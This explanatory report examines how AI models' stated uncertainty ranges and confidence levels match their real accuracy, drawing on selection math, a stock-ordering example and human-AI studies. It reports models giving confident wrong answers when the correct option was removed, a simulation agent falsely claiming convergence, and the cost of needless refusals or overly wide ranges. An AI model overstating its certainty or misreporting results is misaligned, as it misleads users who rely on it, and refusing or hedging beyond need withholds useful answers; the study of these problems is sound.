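A user who asks several models and keeps the narrowest range will tend to pick an overconfident one. Suppose five models have the same best guess, but their ranges contain the truth 60, 70, 75, 80 and 90 percent of the time. The user will keep the range from the 60 percent model because it is the narrowest. The same pattern appears in a teaching example in TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, where three experts each gave 90 percent ranges for five quantities. The narrowest set of ranges contained the truth only once, the next set three times,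 and the most cautious expert's set four times.

Choosing the smallest of several models' prediction sets can break the error bound even if every model meets it. Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets*, illustrate this with methods that return either every possible value or none at all. If each of five independent methods returns the empty set 10 percent of the time, each has 90 percent coverage. But the smallest set contains the truth only when none of the five is empty, which happens 0.9⁵ = 59 percent of the time. In their worst case, one of ten methods, picked at random, returns the empty set each time. Each method still has 90 percent coverage, but the smallest set never contains the truth because it is always empty.

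A user can divide the accepted miss rate by the number of models. With five models and an accepted miss rate of 10 percent, the user would ask each model for a 98 percent range. This works only if those ranges contain the true answer 98 percent of the time, and published tests suggest they don't. A company with a calibration set could instead apply its "narrowest of five" rule to the questions in that set, then correct the chosen ranges as if they came from one model.

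A narrow range can also come from a model that has more information, such as a recent report. The user can't tell from the width alone whether this is the case, so they need a record of how often each model's ranges contain the true value.

Competition could make the problem worse. In the experiments reported in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, advisors were overconfident, which helped them sell their advice, and they became more overconfident when they had to compete. Companies that sell AI models may face a similar temptation if customers prefer the model with the most precise answers.

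### One decision, followed through

Suppose a shop asks an AI for a 90 percent range for next week's demand for a product. The AI replies "400 to 600", and the shop stocks 600. Demand follows a bell curve centred on 500. An unsold unit costs the shop $1, and a missed sale costs $19. With those costs, the best policy is to run out in 5 percent of weeks, so stocking the upper end of a true 90 percent range is exactly right. Here is what happens if the range really covers 75 percent:

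| | Range covers 90% | Range covers 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks with a shortage, per year | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| Missed sales, per year | 66 | 281 |
| Average cost per week | $125 | $208 |

The shop runs out of stock in about four more weeks a year than planned. Missed sales rise even more steeply, to over four times the planned number, because the shortages are also larger.

Of the extra $83 a week, $54 comes from demand being less predictable than the shop believed. The shop should have planned for that cost, but a better range wouldn't remove it. With an accurate 90 percent range of 357 to 643, the shop would stock 643 and pay $179 a week, so the overconfident range costs it about $29 a week more than necessary, or $1,500 a year.

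When demand is 680 and the shop has 600 units, it sells 600, and its sales log shows a figure just inside the range. The log will never contain a value above the upper end, so the shop may not notice the miss unless someone also records when the shelf was empty.

### How people use ranges and stated confidence

People often prefer a narrow range that misses to a wide one that contains the truth. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) had people rank estimates by preference. In one case, which the 1997 paper describes, they told people that the United Nations had 159 members in 1987, and 90 percent preferred the estimate "140–150" to "50–300".

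Choosing the narrow estimate is more reasonable than it may seem. Under the interval score for a 90 percent range, where lower is better, the narrow estimate scores 10 + 20 × 9 = 190 and the wide one scores 250. At the 95 percent level, the penalty for a miss doubles, so the narrow estimate scores 370 and the wide one scores better at 250. Preferring the narrow estimate becomes a problem when someone has asked for high certainty but still judges the reply by how precise it sounds.

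People also find it hard to notice when an AI is overconfident. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 people guess where photos of cities were taken, with advice from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. For a third of them, the AI's stated confidence averaged 80 percent, and only 26 percent recognised that it was overconfident. This group relied more on wrong advice than the group whose AI's stated confidence averaged 70 percent, and advice raised its accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 11.9. The overconfident AI's stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by only ten points, slightly less than the best model's shortfall on 90 percent ranges in QuantSightBench.

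Showing people a model's uncertainty doesn't necessarily help them. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) showed 192 people GPT-4o-mini's answers to eight medical questions. Half of the answers were wrong. People who saw no uncertainty information chose the right answer 66 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for those who saw an overall score, a difference that could be due to chance. Scores for each step of the reasoning led people to search the web on 25 percent of questions instead of 34 percent, so they made less use of a check that might have caught an error. The scores came from the model itself and may have been poor, so the experiment doesn't show how people would use accurate ones.

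Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, show how much the quality of a warning matters. They asked 210 people to judge whether an AI had placed the intended piece in a puzzle. People who saw only the AI's usual message accepted 78 percent of its wrong moves. When the researchers added a precise description of each piece, and an expression of doubt on moves they knew to be wrong, people accepted only 36 percent of the wrong moves and still accepted 74 percent of the right ones. But an AI doesn't have that information about which moves are wrong, and when the doubts were based on the model's uncertainty instead, they no longer helped people make better decisions.

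Explanations can also make an error harder to notice. In Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, people judged an AI's answers to hard science and maths problems. An explanation that argued for the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 60 to 74 percent, and of wrong ones from 54 to 58 percent. An explanation that argued both for and against the answer raised acceptance of right answers to 68 percent and lowered acceptance of wrong ones to 47 percent. With 25 people in each group, the drop from 54 to 47 percent could easily be chance, but it seems worth trying to have the AI state what could push the true value outside its range.

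### Confident answers when the right one is missing

Unnoticed errors are an obvious worry in medicine. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, with the correct option in each question replaced by "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average stated confidence | Wrong, with confidence above 80% |
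|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 86% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 87% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 100% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 69% | 18.6% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 15.6% | 97% | 82.8% |

(The last row contains an error somewhere. The paper also says that 79.8 percent of LLaMA's replies were wrong, which can't be less than the share that were both wrong and confident.)

GPT-5 rarely chose the safe option, but it gave most of its wrong answers with lower confidence. A program that withheld answers at or below 80 percent confidence would have stopped about three quarters of GPT-5's wrong answers, but less than a third of GPT-4o's. GPT-5's results also show that a model can be well calibrated on ordinary questions but not on unusual ones. When the correct option was present, it was right 83 percent of the time and stated 81 percent confidence.

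The test is a rough stand-in for missing clinical information, because the description of the patient was still complete. A model could reasonably think it had enough information but the list of answers was wrong, and pick the closest option. In a separate test, Tahermazandarani and colleagues kept the correct option and added warnings that details might be missing. The models' confidence barely changed, but no details had been removed, so this isn't clearly a mistake.

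No doctor or patient took part, so the harm to patients is inferred. No documented incident has turned up of a real loss traced to an AI's missed numerical bound. The closest recorded failures are the simulation agent's false claim of convergence and the accuracy targets that LOTUS and ScaleDoc missed. Researchers found these failures because they could check the results. The lack of incidents is only weak evidence that little harm occurs, since a shop owner who runs out of stock will probably blame unusual demand rather than an AI's missed bound.

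### The cost of too much caution

Ranges that are too wide also cost money. If the AI in the shop example gave a 99 percent range when asked for 90 percent, the upper end would be 724. The shop would almost never run out, but unsold stock would raise its average cost to $227 a week, more than the $208 it pays with the range that covers only 75 percent. If each missed sale cost more, the wider range could be cheaper, but a user who needs that much protection can ask for a higher level.

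In the experiment with city photos, an underconfident AI did about as much harm as an overconfident one. When the AI stated 60 percent confidence on average and was right 70 percent of the time, people rejected more of its good advice. Their accuracy rose by only 6.5 points, compared with 7.2 for the group with the overconfident AI.

A refusal deprives the user of the answer's value, which may be very small if the user can look the figure up. But someone who has to order stock today will still choose a number, perhaps with a worse method. Moon's external program came close to 90 percent accuracy only by withholding nearly every answer.

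### What to reply when the bound can't be met

An AI that can't meet the requested bound can refuse, widen its range, or give the range with a warning. The evidence for refusing comes mostly from studies of people. In *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (2008), people could choose how precise to make their answers. Those who knew little often gave answers they weren't confident enough in, because a safer answer would have been too vague. A "don't know" option let them avoid this conflict, but the medical test suggests that models often won't use such an option.

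Widening the range has the best evidence if there is a calibration set, since conformal corrections bring average coverage close to the requested level on similar questions. Without a calibration set, nobody knows how much wider the range should be. When Yaniv and Foster asked students for 95 percent ranges, the typical student would have had to make them 17 times as wide to reach 95 percent coverage. How much people gain from tested ranges is also unclear. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that researchers still lack a deep understanding of how people use them.

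The evidence for warnings is mixed. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that people were better at judging answers when the wording reflected the model's internal confidence. In a second experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues told people whether the AI was overconfident and gave them feedback on its answers. The share who recognised overconfidence rose from 26 to 74 percent, but people lost trust in the AI's good advice, and their results didn't improve.

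A warning that includes the measured coverage should be more useful than the word "untested", because the user can act on it. None of these experiments tested such a warning with ranges. For the shop, it might read: "My range is 400 to 600. Over the past 100 weeks, ranges like this contained the actual demand 75 percent of the time, which is less than the 90 percent you asked for. Based on that record, you would need a range of about 357 to 643 to reach 90 percent."

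If there is no record of how often the model's 90 percent ranges contain the true value, the AI should say that the 90 percent is only the model's judgement, explain what the range is based on, and describe the data someone would need to test it. An AI that can't meet a 5 percent tolerance should say so, give its best estimate if that is still useful, and name the source or sample size that would be enough to meet it.
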